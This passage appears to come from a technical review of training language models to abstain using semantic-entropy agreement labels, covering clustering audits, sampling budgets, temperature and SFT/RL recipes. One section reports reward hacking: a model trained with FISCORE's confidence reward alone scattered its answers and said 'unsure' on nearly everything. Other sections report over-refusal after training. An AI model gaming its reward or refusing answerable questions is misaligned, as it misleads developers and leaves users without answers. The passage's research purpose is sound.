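A language model can judge directly whether two answers mean the same thing, without a separate entailment test in each direction. Liang and colleagues list this among the standard options and note that the model can return either a label or a graded score. Asking "Do these two answers mean the same in reply to this question?" takes one call per pair instead of two, and the prompt can include instructions for handling dates and lists. The verdicts aren't guaranteed to be consistent and can still depend on the order of the answers.

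Embedding clustering groups answers without judging each pair. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and a standard clustering program groups the answers whose embeddings are close together. Texts with similar meanings should have close embeddings. In the comparison by McCabe and colleagues, embedding methods agreed with the annotator on 60% to 82% of pairs. The best settings nearly matched two-way entailment, but results depended heavily on how close two answers had to be to count as neighbours. McCabe and colleagues object that similar answers are not always equivalent, so neighbouring years cause the same problem here as they do for partial credit.

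Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, propose a more careful version. They embed each answer together with its question and try different numbers of clusters. Each cluster has an actual answer at its centre, so a person can read the central answers to see what each cluster stands for. The program discards any grouping with a cluster that is too loose, then looks for tight clusters that lie far apart and stops adding clusters when the improvement becomes small. They report that, on five datasets, this detected wrong answers nearly as well as entailment clustering, and sometimes better.

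The method has two drawbacks for training labels. First, unless all the embeddings are practically identical, the program always forms at least two clusters, so two wordings of a known answer can push the entropy above zero. With ten samples and entropy computed from counts, the lowest possible score would then be 0.33. This matters more for comparing a score with a fixed threshold than for ranking questions, which is what Raveendran and colleagues tested. Second, they tuned the settings for each model and dataset by how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, which requires gold answers. A developer without gold answers could instead tune the settings against a few hundred hand-made clusters.

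Measuring agreement with the standard response, as Cole and colleagues did, needs no clustering, so the order of the samples has no effect and no chain of matches can form. But every sample is compared with the same response, so an unusual standard response can spoil all the comparisons. Suppose the standard response is "1 October 1998", seven samples are "1998" and three give the full date. A strict test gives 30% agreement, while clustering would give a majority share of 70%. Accepting a match when the standard response entails the sample would fix this case, but it would also accept a vague sample such as "in the 1990s".

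### Auditing clusters by hand

A developer can check the clusters before training without knowing the correct answers, because the check only requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. Technical questions may require someone who knows the field's synonyms.

1. Write down the grouping rules, with examples for names, dates, lists and extra detail. A useful test is whether the person who asked the question would treat two answers as the same reply.
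2. Divide the questions into those with zero entropy, those near the threshold and the rest. Draw about 50 at random from each part. Questions near the threshold deserve extra attention because a small error can flip their labels, but merges can hide among those with zero entropy.
3. Show the auditor each question with its ten samples in random order. Hide the program's clusters, the entropy and the label, and have the auditor sort the samples. Ask a second person to sort at least 30 of the same questions, since the program can't be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other.
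4. Count the two errors separately. The split rate is the share of pairs that the auditor put together and the program put apart. The merge rate is the share of pairs that the auditor put apart and the program put together.
5. Recompute the entropy from the auditor's clusters and apply the same threshold. Count how many labels change from "abstain" to "answer", which points to splits, and how many change from "answer" to "abstain", which points to merges.
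6. Weight the results by the size of each part. Suppose 2,000 training questions include 1,000 with zero entropy, 400 near the threshold and 600 others, and the auditor changes 1, 10 and 2 labels out of 50 in each. The estimate is 20 + 80 + 24 = 124 spoiled labels, or 6.2%. The raw count of 13 in 150 would have suggested 8.7%.
7. Shuffle the samples and run the clustering program again on the whole training set, several times. Any label that changes depends on the order of the answers. This needs no human work, and the unstable questions can go to the auditor or out of the training set.
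8. If splits dominate, attach the question if the program doesn't already do so, ask for shorter answers or try another entailment model. If merges dominate, make the test stricter. Then repeat the audit on new questions, because the changes may suit only the ones already checked.

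## How many samples, at what temperature, at what cost

Even with perfect clustering, a question's label depends on which answers the model happened to give. Another ten samples might split differently and change the label. Drawing more samples makes this less likely but takes more computation. The temperature also affects how much the samples vary.

### Chance

Suppose a model gives its main answer with probability 0.7, and the developer labels a question "answer" if more than half of the samples agree. With unlimited samples, this question would always get the label "answer". With ten samples, the main answer appears five times or fewer in about 15% of draws, so the question gets the label "abstain" instead. This happens in about 5% of draws with 20 samples and 0.6% with 40.

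With ten samples, many of the majority rule's failures are ties, since the main answer appears exactly five times in 10% of draws. The rule therefore works better with an odd number of samples, and with nine it fails only 10% of the time.

A stricter rule causes errors on different questions. If at least nine of ten samples must agree, a main answer with probability 0.7 passes by luck in 15% of sets of ten, and one with probability 0.9 fails in 26%. The standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7, that is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.07 with 40, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

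### Bias

Chance can move a score up or down, but entropy computed from counts is also too low on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, so the true entropy is 0.69. Two samples match half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average is 0.35. With ten samples, the average rises to 0.64.

The shortfall in estimated entropy is larger when a model has many rare answers. An answer with probability 0.05 is missing from ten samples 60% of the time. Because n samples can contain at most n meanings, their entropy can't exceed ln n. For five samples the limit is 1.61 nats, so with a threshold of 2 nats no question would get the label "abstain", even if all five answers differed. Reaching that threshold takes at least eight samples.

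A threshold chosen for one sample size may therefore fail at another. Agreement with the standard response doesn't have this bias, because the share of samples that match a fixed answer equals, on average, the true probability of a match, although the share still varies by chance.

### Correcting for answers that no sample gave

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. Species caught only once suggest that others remain unseen. McCabe and colleagues apply this reasoning to meanings, starting from a standard estimate:

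estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f)

Here n is the number of samples, k is the number of different meanings among them, and f is the number of meanings that appeared exactly once. In ten samples, Model B gave seven different years for the Suez Canal, five of them only once, so the estimate is 7 × 10 / 5 = 14 different years.

An entropy correction from ecology uses the same counts. It shrinks the observed shares to allow for unseen answers, then gives rare answers extra weight to compensate for the missing ones. This raises Model B's entropy from 1.83 to 2.57, above the uncorrected maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. For the 6/3/1 split between 1869, 1859 and 1867, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06, which would change the label if the threshold were 1 nat.

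The formula for the number of meanings divides by zero if every sample has a different meaning, and adds nothing to the plain count if no meaning appears exactly once. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate based on the entailment model's probabilities. They tested this hybrid on five models and four question sets, comparing entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100. The hybrid came closer than the plain count in all 20 combinations. On BioASQ, the root-mean-square error fell from about 1.3–1.4 nats to 0.8–0.9, which is still large for a developer whose threshold is 1 nat.

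Corrections like these can also magnify clustering mistakes. If the program wrongly puts one of ten equivalent answers in its own cluster, the ecological correction treats that answer as evidence of unseen meanings and raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, this changes the label to "abstain".

In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the answers that no sample gave. They assume a value for it, shrink the observed answers' shares accordingly, and spread the missing mass over an estimated number of unseen answers. They then calculate how much probability the same number of samples should miss on average, and look for the assumed value at which the two match.

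This worked well in simulations with 72 known distributions and ten draws at a time. When there were more possible answers than draws and all were equally likely, the typical error fell from 1.39 nats to 0.49. The benefit was smaller when McCabe and Huang used the scores to detect wrong answers from five language models. SENECA and four older corrections all beat plain semantic entropy, but their average AUROCs were within about 0.0006 of one another. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so a more accurate entropy estimate may not improve it. If all samples for a question agree, SENECA returns the plain estimate of zero, so it can't change that question's label.

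A third correction also uses the probabilities of the sampled texts. If a model gave the text "1869" a probability of 0.6, the meaning "1869" must have a probability of at least 0.6, however few samples there are. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) combines such lower limits with the counts in a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a broad belief about the possible distributions and narrows it with each sample. This gives an expected entropy and a measure of how uncertain that value is.

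They tested three models on four question sets and report that their method needed 41% fewer generations on average to detect wrong answers equally well. A developer who now draws ten samples would need about six. The method helps most when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for plain counts, and 0.763 with five samples, against 0.734. The method needs access to token probabilities, which developers who fine-tune their own model usually have.

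### Where more samples stop helping

Drawing more samples soon stops improving the detection of wrong answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 with a Llama model on Natural Questions, and the AUROC stayed largely the same. Calibration, meaning how closely the scores match the actual chance that an answer is correct, improved up to about ten samples and only slightly after that. Calibration matters for labels because a threshold depends on the scores' values as well as their ranking.

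Training may need even fewer samples. Ni and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict its own agreement scores from the question alone. They repeated the training with scores computed from different numbers of samples, and measured how well both the scores and the trained model's predictions separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Samples per question | AUROC of the scores | AUROC of the trained model |
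|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.715 |
| 10 | 0.728 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.712 |

The scores improved with more samples, but the model trained on them hardly changed. When trained on scores from two samples, the model did better than those scores. Chance errors push some scores up and others down, so the errors can largely cancel out over more than half a million training questions.

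This may not hold for the small training sets in abstention experiments, because errors have less chance to cancel across only 2,000 questions. Ni and colleagues also trained the model to predict a number, whereas an agreement label reduces each score to "answer" or "abstain". Bias doesn't cancel, because it pushes all the entropies in the same direction. Extra samples also can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

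### What temperature does to agreement

Changing the temperature to T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens instead. It keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.9. To see the effect on agreement, suppose each year is a single token:

| Setting | 1869 | 1859 | 1867 | Entropy |
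|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 1, nucleus 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the question gets "abstain" at temperatures 1 and 2 but "answer" at temperature 0.5 or with nucleus sampling, even though the model's knowledge is the same in every row. A threshold should therefore be set for a particular temperature and nucleus setting, and developers should check whether their software applies nucleus sampling by default.

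One way around this is to label a fixed share of questions "abstain", for example the 30% with the highest entropy, so that the threshold moves with the temperature. But the questions may still rank differently at the two temperatures, because real answers have many tokens and temperature affects how each one is sampled.

### Choosing a temperature

Lamb and colleagues used temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature for each model on questions with reference answers, so that the adjusted token probabilities reflect how often the model's predictions are right. They compared the fitted temperature with two common fixed settings. The AUROCs below, for Qwen2.5-7B with entropy computed from counts, measure how well the entropy predicted whether the answer at temperature zero was correct.

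| Question set | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD, with passages | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

Temperature 1.0 did worst on all three datasets. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, lowering it to 0.5 brought most of the improvement. A more complex method that predicts a separate temperature for each token did worse than the single fitted value, and on SQuAD, at 0.575, it was worse than no adjustment. Lamb and colleagues suggest that this method adapts too closely to filler words. Temperature scaling leaves the standard response unchanged, because dividing all the token scores by the same number doesn't change which token scores highest.

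These results concern detection, but they should also worry developers who label at temperature 1.0, as Tjandra and colleagues did. There is little direct evidence on the best temperature for labelling. Ciosek and colleagues, for example, kept the usual temperatures of 1.0 for the samples and 0.1 for the answer under test, because tuning them would have required too many generations.

The best temperature for labeling probably also depends on the agreement threshold. A low temperature can make guesses look consistent, and a high one can make known answers look uncertain. A lower temperature may therefore keep more of the known answers when all ten samples must agree, while a higher one may catch more guesses when six are enough. Fitting the temperature requires some gold answers, though a developer without any could try fitting it on a public question set.

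Raising the temperature is a crude way to find different meanings, since much of the extra variety is only in the wording. Aichberger and colleagues instead find the words in a first answer that matter most to its meaning, replace one with a likely alternative and let the model continue from there. By the tenth answer, this had produced 74% more meaning clusters than ordinary sampling on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. It also took 15% to 33% less computation across three datasets, because the model reuses the start of the first answer. The team tested the method on OPT models from 2022, so the reduction may differ for newer models. Because the method favors answers that differ in meaning, developers can't just count the results and need to weight each answer to correct for this.

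### A worked budget

HonestyBench, the question collection that Ni and colleagues built, contains 567,647 training questions. Twenty samples per question make about 11.4 million generations, and the standard responses bring the total to 11.9 million. Ni and colleagues did this for three models, for a total of about 36 million generations.

Comparing the answers adds work. Ten samples need up to 90 entailment checks per question, two for each of the 45 pairs. If all ten agree, 18 checks are enough, because each new answer needs comparing only with the first cluster. Twenty samples need up to 380 checks per question, or up to 216 million for all of HonestyBench. Ni and colleagues avoided most of this by comparing each sample only with the standard response.

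The amount of computation the checks need depends on the size of the entailment model. Aichberger and colleagues used one with a few hundred million parameters and considered its computation minor compared with generation. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so processing 80 tokens for one check with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as generating 23 answers of 30 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. With Llama-3-70B as the entailment model, the checks could therefore take far more computation than the samples.

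McCabe and Huang estimate that their experiments, with five models and nearly 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, took 30 to 35 GPU-hours. If they drew ten samples and one standard response per question, they generated about 10,000 answers per GPU-hour. At that rate, labelling HonestyBench for one model would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, not counting any comparisons of the answers.

Consider again the hospital with 10,000 questions from its staff. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3, and an expert paid $60 an hour needs three minutes to write each gold answer:

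| Item | Number | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard responses and ten samples each | 110,000 | $33 |
| Checks by a 70-billion-parameter model if all samples agree | 180,000 | $1,200 |
| The same checks if all samples differ | 900,000 | $6,200 |
| Gold answers | 10,000 | $30,000 |

The prices are assumptions, and the estimated cost of the checks is probably too high, because GPUs process input text faster than they generate output. Even so, for one model, agreement labels are much cheaper than gold answers. At the highest estimate, the gold answers would cost about as much as labelling five models in turn by agreement. If a small entailment model does the checks, the gold answers would cost as much as labelling hundreds of models.

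When gold answers already exist, agreement labels take more compute than gold labels. For HonestyBench, agreement labels take 21 generations per question, while gold labels take as few as one. Sampling also takes more compute when outputs are long, especially for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer. Once trained, a semantic-entropy probe can avoid most of the sampling.

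### Spending more on borderline questions

Drawing ten samples for every question wastes computation on questions whose label is clear after fewer. Adaptive sampling stops early on those and continues on the rest. Ciosek and colleagues keep drawing samples until the uncertainty of their entropy estimate is small enough. The inequality in their published stopping condition is backwards and needs to be reversed, because as printed it would end sampling when the uncertainty is large.

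For labels, the exact entropy matters less than which side of the threshold it falls on, so sampling can stop once the label is certain. Suppose at least nine of ten samples must match the standard response for the label to be "answer". Sampling can then stop after two mismatches, when the label must be "abstain", or after nine matches, when it must be "answer". This takes about three samples on average if each has a 30% chance of matching, and nine if every sample matches.

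Stopping on weaker evidence is risky. If three matching samples were enough for "answer", a model whose samples match only half the time would pass 12.5% of the time, compared with about 1% under the nine-of-ten rule.

Some questions with short answers can be labeled from a single generation. If the standard response has a probability of at least 0.9 at temperature 1, at least 90% of samples would repeat it word for word in the long run, so the developer can label the question "answer" without drawing more samples. This probability must be the product of all the token probabilities, because their geometric mean would make long answers look too certain.

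The developer can use the saved compute to draw more samples for questions near the threshold, where they are most likely to correct the label. Sampling in two or three rounds may be best, because GPUs generate several samples for the same question more efficiently together than one at a time.

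## Training the model on agreement labels

The developer turns each question's agreement score into a training target and fine-tunes the model on these targets. Tjandra and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the targets stay fixed. With reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers during training, and a program rewards the ones that fit a rule.

### The supervised recipe

In the recipe of Tjandra and colleagues, the target is "I don't know the answer." if a question's semantic entropy is above the threshold, and the standard response otherwise. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reproduce these targets by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

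loss = −Σ ln p(target token | question, earlier target tokens)

Suppose the target is "I don't know the answer." and the model gives the first token, "I", a probability of 0.01. That token adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. The rest of the phrase soon becomes almost certain, so the first token in effect determines whether the model abstains. The model has to choose that token from the question alone, without drawing any samples.

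Besides the 2,000 training questions from each dataset, the researchers kept 500 for validation. To save computation, they used LoRA, a method that freezes the model and adds a small trainable correction to some of its matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. They used rank 8, so correcting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. They corrected only the query and value projections, two of the matrices the model uses to combine information from different tokens. Training took seven passes through the data in batches of 48, or about 290 steps for one dataset.

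The tuned models didn't reproduce all the targets even on the training questions. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that the low rank and the small training set limited the results. Label noise may also contribute, because a model can't predict a label from the question when the label was decided by chance.

### R-Tuning-U keeps the answer

R-Tuning-U, the earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, trains a different behaviour. It keeps every answer and marks the most uncertain half of the questions as unsure. If Model B's Suez question falls in that half, the training target is the gold answer, 1869, followed by a fixed question about whether the model is sure and the reply "I am unsure".

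The model is therefore never trained to decline a question. In use, it answers first, then a program adds the same prompt, and the model completes it with "sure" or "unsure". The developer can then hide the answers labelled "unsure".

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with one of 16 phrases such as "It is not known", but they describe this version for gold labels. They preferred to keep the answer because replacing it discards gold answers, and because a model that declines can't also give its best guess.

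Later comparisons use the name R-Tuning-U for a version that does replace the answer. Tjandra and colleagues gave it the same targets and threshold search as their own method, so their comparison mostly tests string entropy against semantic entropy. On sentence-length answers, the average distance from ideal behaviour was 0.521 with string entropy, 0.364 with semantic entropy using Llama-3-70B as the entailment model, and 0.380 without training. On short answers, the two types of entropy gave almost equal distances, at 0.438 and 0.428. String entropy handles varied wording poorly, which would explain the larger gap on sentence-length answers.

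### Where to draw the line

Tjandra and colleagues tried nine evenly spaced entropy thresholds, from 0.25 to 2.25 nats, but equal steps in the threshold don't change its strictness equally. Ten answers can divide into clusters in only 42 ways, so the entropy can take only a few dozen values. For each threshold, the table gives the smallest majority that can still get the label "answer".

| Threshold | Smallest majority | Example of such a split | Its entropy |
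|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 9/1 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 5 of 10 | 5/5 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 5 of 10 | 5/4/1 | 0.94 |
| 1.25 | 4 of 10 | 4/3/3 | 1.09 |
| 1.50 | 3 of 10 | 3/3/3/1 | 1.31 |
| 1.75 | 2 of 10 | 2/2/2/2/2 | 1.61 |
| 2.00 | 2 of 10 | 2/2/2/1/1/1/1 | 1.89 |
| 2.25 | 2 of 10 | one pair, eight single answers | 2.16 |

Raising the entropy threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 loosens the rule from requiring nine matching answers out of ten to accepting an even split. No entropy threshold is equivalent to "at least eight of ten answers match", because a 7/3 split has lower entropy than an 8/1/1 split. A developer who wants that rule should use majority share instead.

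The alternative is to label a fixed proportion of the questions "abstain", as R-Tuning-U does with half. This guarantees enough examples of each label, but the proportion doesn't depend on how many questions the model can answer correctly. Suppose all ten samples agree on 600 of 1,000 questions. Labeling the most uncertain 500 "abstain" then includes 100 questions with perfect agreement, chosen arbitrarily because their scores are tied. If the model is guessing on 800 questions, the same rule labels 300 of those guesses "answer".

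Training the model to express uncertainty on a fixed proportion of questions gives the developer direct control over how cautious it becomes. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) do this in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, using a score that needs no sampling. The model answers each question once, and the score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The lowest-scoring fraction of questions gets the target "I'm not sure." and the rest keep the model's own answer.

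They tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on trivia and questions about lesser-known entities, using another language model as judge. For each model, they set the fraction so that the trained model answered about as often as a version trained on gold labels, and found no detectable difference in error rates between the two. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong, compared with 44.5% before training. But assuming the untrained model answered every question, correct answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 32%. Qwen3-4B answered only 9% of the questions after training. The choice of fraction should therefore take into account how many answers are lost as well as the error rate.

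Developers can also drop borderline questions to reduce labeling errors. Suppose a question is labeled "answer" if at least eight of ten samples agree, and "abstain" otherwise. A question whose main answer has probability 0.9 is labeled "abstain" by chance 7% of the time, and one whose main answer has probability 0.5 is labeled "answer" 5.5% of the time. These errors fall to 0.2% and 1.1% if "answer" requires at least nine matches, "abstain" requires five or fewer, and the developer discards everything between. But the model then gets no training on questions of middling difficulty, where it most needs to learn the boundary between answering and abstaining. Tjandra and colleagues kept every question.

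Balancing the two labels changes how often the model declines. Suppose 20% of the labels are "abstain", and the developer discards "answer" examples until the split is even. This multiplies the odds of "abstain" by four, so a question that had a 25% chance of that label now has a 57% chance. At temperature zero, a model that has learned the new odds will decline that question and any other whose original chance was above 20%. That may suit a developer who considers a false answer much worse than a refusal, but changing the threshold would achieve the same effect more openly.

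When most training targets are refusals, a weak model can learn to refuse too often, even without rebalancing. In the replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B answered only about 27% of the MMLU test questions correctly before training, so most of its training targets were refusals. After training, it attempted fewer than 10% of the questions. LLaMA-13B answered 41% correctly before training and attempted 43% afterwards.

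### The gold answers behind the threshold

Tjandra and colleagues made their training labels without gold answers but used gold answers to choose the threshold. For each dataset, they trained a separate model at each of the nine thresholds, scored its answers to the 500 validation questions against the gold answers, and kept the threshold with the lowest distance.

They then repeated the training three times at the chosen threshold and reported the results on the same 500 questions. Picking the best of nine scores makes the chosen threshold look a little better than it is. With 500 questions, an error rate of 35% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences in these results could be due to chance.

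Their tests on other datasets avoid this problem. These distances are for sentence-length answers and Llama-3-70B labels, averaged over models trained on each of the three other datasets.

| Test dataset | No training | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| BioASQ | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Natural Questions | 0.448 | 0.428 |
| SQuAD | 0.583 | 0.538 |

Training helped where the untrained model was often wrong and hurt where it was usually right. The distance measure partly explains this. If a model answers every question, declining a few lowers the distance only if more than half of the declined answers were wrong. This condition is easy to meet on SQuAD, where 58% of all answers were wrong, and hard to meet on TriviaQA, where 19% were.

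A developer without gold answers can set a threshold, for example by requiring that nine of ten samples agree, but can't find out whether a looser rule would have served users better.

### Labels go stale

Agreement labels describe the model that produced the samples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that sampling in advance takes a lot of computation and ties the labels to one checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Suppose a developer labels a set of medical questions and then trains the model on medical textbooks. The model may now correctly answer every time a question to which it used to give seven different answers, but the target answer in the training data is still "I don't know the answer." Fine-tuning on the old labels would suppress what the model learned from the textbooks.

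Labels can become outdated during fine-tuning. With the recipe of Tjandra and colleagues, the effect is probably small because the "answer" targets are the model's own responses and contain no new facts. Asaria and colleagues trained their six models only on the models' own answers, and the error rates stayed about the same. The problem is greater with R-Tuning-U, which also trains on the gold answers to the uncertain questions. The model may learn the year the canal opened from the same example that teaches it to say it is unsure.

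Developers could sample again and relabel at intervals, repeating the full computation each time. Reinforcement learning includes resampling and relabeling in the training. The model answers each question with its current parameters, and a program measures agreement among those answers.

### Rewarding "sure" and "unsure"

FISCORE, the method that An and Xu (2025) propose in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, works this way. In each training step:

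1. The model replies to a question ten times at temperature 1.0. Each reply contains a short answer, then "sure" or "unsure".
2. DeBERTa groups the ten answers by meaning.
3. Replies in a cluster of at least five earn a confidence reward of 1 for "sure". Replies in smaller clusters earn 1 for "unsure". All others earn 0.
4. The program adds any other rewards, subtracts the average of the ten totals from each reply's total, and divides by their standard deviation.
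5. Training makes replies with positive results more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Steps 4 and 5 follow GRPO, a standard algorithm that suits the purpose because it already requires several replies to each question. An and Xu count "unsure" as an abstention.

The earlier 6/3/1 split between 1869, 1859 and 1867 has an entropy of 0.90, so with a threshold of 1, supervised fine-tuning would label the whole question "answer". FISCORE instead rewards "sure" after 1869 and "unsure" after 1859 or 1867. The model can therefore learn to judge the particular answer it has just given, which helps when it happens to sample one of its less likely answers.

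When ten replies split 5/5 between two answers, both clusters meet the cutoff of half, so either answer earns the reward for "sure", even if the two contradict each other. An and Xu removed questions with an entropy below 1 before training, which excludes such splits at the start, but the model's answers can still come to split this way later.

The full reward has two more parts. A reply can earn 2 for following the required format and 4 for matching the gold answer, so FISCORE isn't free of gold answers either. A reply in the right format earns these totals:

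| Answer | Cluster | "Sure" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | five or more | 7 | 6 |
| Right | fewer than five | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong | five or more | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | fewer than five | 2 | 3 |

A right answer earns the same 4 points whichever word follows it. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, no reply earns those points, and the replies differ only in their confidence reward, which is higher for "sure". FISCORE can therefore strengthen a consistent error, even with gold answers in the reward, unless at least one of the ten replies is right.

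### Why the model became unsure of everything

An and Xu took the gold answers out of the reward by setting the weight of the accuracy reward to zero. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, it expressed uncertainty on almost every TriviaQA question. With higher weights, the model answered more of the questions it could get right, and weights above 1 gave the best overall balance.

The model's behaviour makes sense given the reward, because without the 4 points for accuracy, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. The reward depends only on whether the model's confidence word matches the cluster size, and the model controls both. It can get the full reward by giving ten different answers and labelling each one unsure, even when it could have answered correctly.

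It could also earn full marks by repeating one answer and saying "sure". An and Xu had worried about this version of the trick, and it was their stated reason for adding the accuracy reward. Their choice of training questions helps explain why the model went the other way. With an entropy of at least 1, the largest of the clusters can't hold more than six of ten answers. Before the answers change, a model that always uses the same word would earn these average confidence rewards:

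| Largest cluster | Always "sure" | Always "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 1 |

Saying "unsure" gets more reward unless clusters of six are very common. It is also easier to learn, because the same word works for every question, while "sure" requires the model to settle on an answer to each question separately. Once the model has learned to say "unsure", it can get the remaining reward by varying its answers until no cluster reaches five.

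Once it does this everywhere, all ten replies earn the same reward. Subtracting the average leaves zero for each, so the rewards no longer push the model in any direction. Only the penalty for moving away from the original model could pull it back.

An and Xu call this reward hacking, meaning that the model collects the reward without doing what the developer wanted. The accuracy reward counters it by reducing the total reward for scattered guesses. A developer without gold answers could instead measure agreement among samples from a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model couldn't change how those samples cluster, so it would gain nothing by scattering its answers, but the labels would become outdated again as it trained.

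### What reinforcement learning improved

An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 ParaRel questions and tested them on ParaRel and three other datasets, including SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They compared FISCORE with semantic-entropy tuning and with GRPO-SE, which uses GRPO with one uncertainty signal for the whole question.

For the reliability score, a question is known if the original model answered it correctly. One part of the score measures how well the trained model answers the known questions, and the other measures how well it declines the unknown ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, so a model that declines everything gets zero. The maximum score is 100.

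| Model and test set | Semantic-entropy tuning | GRPO-SE | FISCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ParaRel | 76.6 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 47.7 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 40.0 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| Llama, SciQ | 31.0 | 57.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen, ParaRel | 76.5 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 47.2 | 55.3 | 66.8 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 54.0 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

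On the dataset used for training, FISCORE had no clear advantage. On the other datasets, supervised tuning made the models decline to answer far too often. The share of all TriviaQA questions that Llama answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 24.0% with supervised tuning, but only to 61.7% with FISCORE.

Much of this improvement had already appeared with GRPO-SE. For Llama on TriviaQA, switching from supervised tuning to GRPO-SE accounts for 17.3 of the 23.1 points gained. Some of those points may come from the output format, since both reinforcement-learning methods let the model write an answer before judging it, while the supervised model has to decline without writing an answer first.

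The evidence for the finer reward is also less clear than it looks in the table. FISCORE's reward for matching gold answers taught the models new facts, and Llama's accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. The reliability score has no category for questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, so it can't properly count this gain.

FISCORE also takes three to four times as long as the untrained model to generate replies, partly because the trained model writes out a full answer even when it then expresses uncertainty. Drawing more than ten replies per question in training brought almost no further improvement.

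### Using entropy as an input

Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UAlign*, give the uncertainty scores to the model as input instead of turning them into labels. They sample ten answers per question at temperature 0.2, each with a different worked example in the prompt, and compute the semantic entropy and the share of answers that match the gold answer. They train one model to predict each number from the question alone. They then add both predictions to the prompt of the answering model and to the input of a reward model that estimates whether an answer is correct. Finally, they train the answering model by reinforcement learning, using that estimate as the reward.

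The labels here depend mostly on gold answers. The target becomes "Sorry, I don't know." only if all ten answers are wrong, so a question with one right answer and nine differing wrong ones still counts as known.

Xue and colleagues remove one number at a time on Llama-3-8B to show how much the entropy adds. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and refuses.

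| Version | Three familiar datasets | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 43.7 | 55.9 |
| Gold-based share only | 44.3 | 54.4 |
| Entropy only | 41.0 | 52.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without either | 41.7 | 48.4 |

On familiar datasets, entropy didn't improve the score, either on its own or when added to the gold-based share. On the new dataset, it improved the score by 3.7 points on its own and by 1.5 points when added to the gold-based share. Entropy may therefore be more useful for questions unlike those in the training set, though one new dataset is weak evidence.

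### One trained model, one answer rate

A developer could skip this training and instead sample ten answers to each user's question, withholding the reply if too few of them agree. The developer could then change how often the system answers at any time by adjusting the agreement threshold. After abstention training, changing that rate usually requires training the model again.

With reinforcement learning, changing the reward for abstaining may not change how often a model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied TruthRL, which checks responses against gold answers and gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. When they retrained with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions answered hardly changed. They cite other work that attributes this to the training signal fading.

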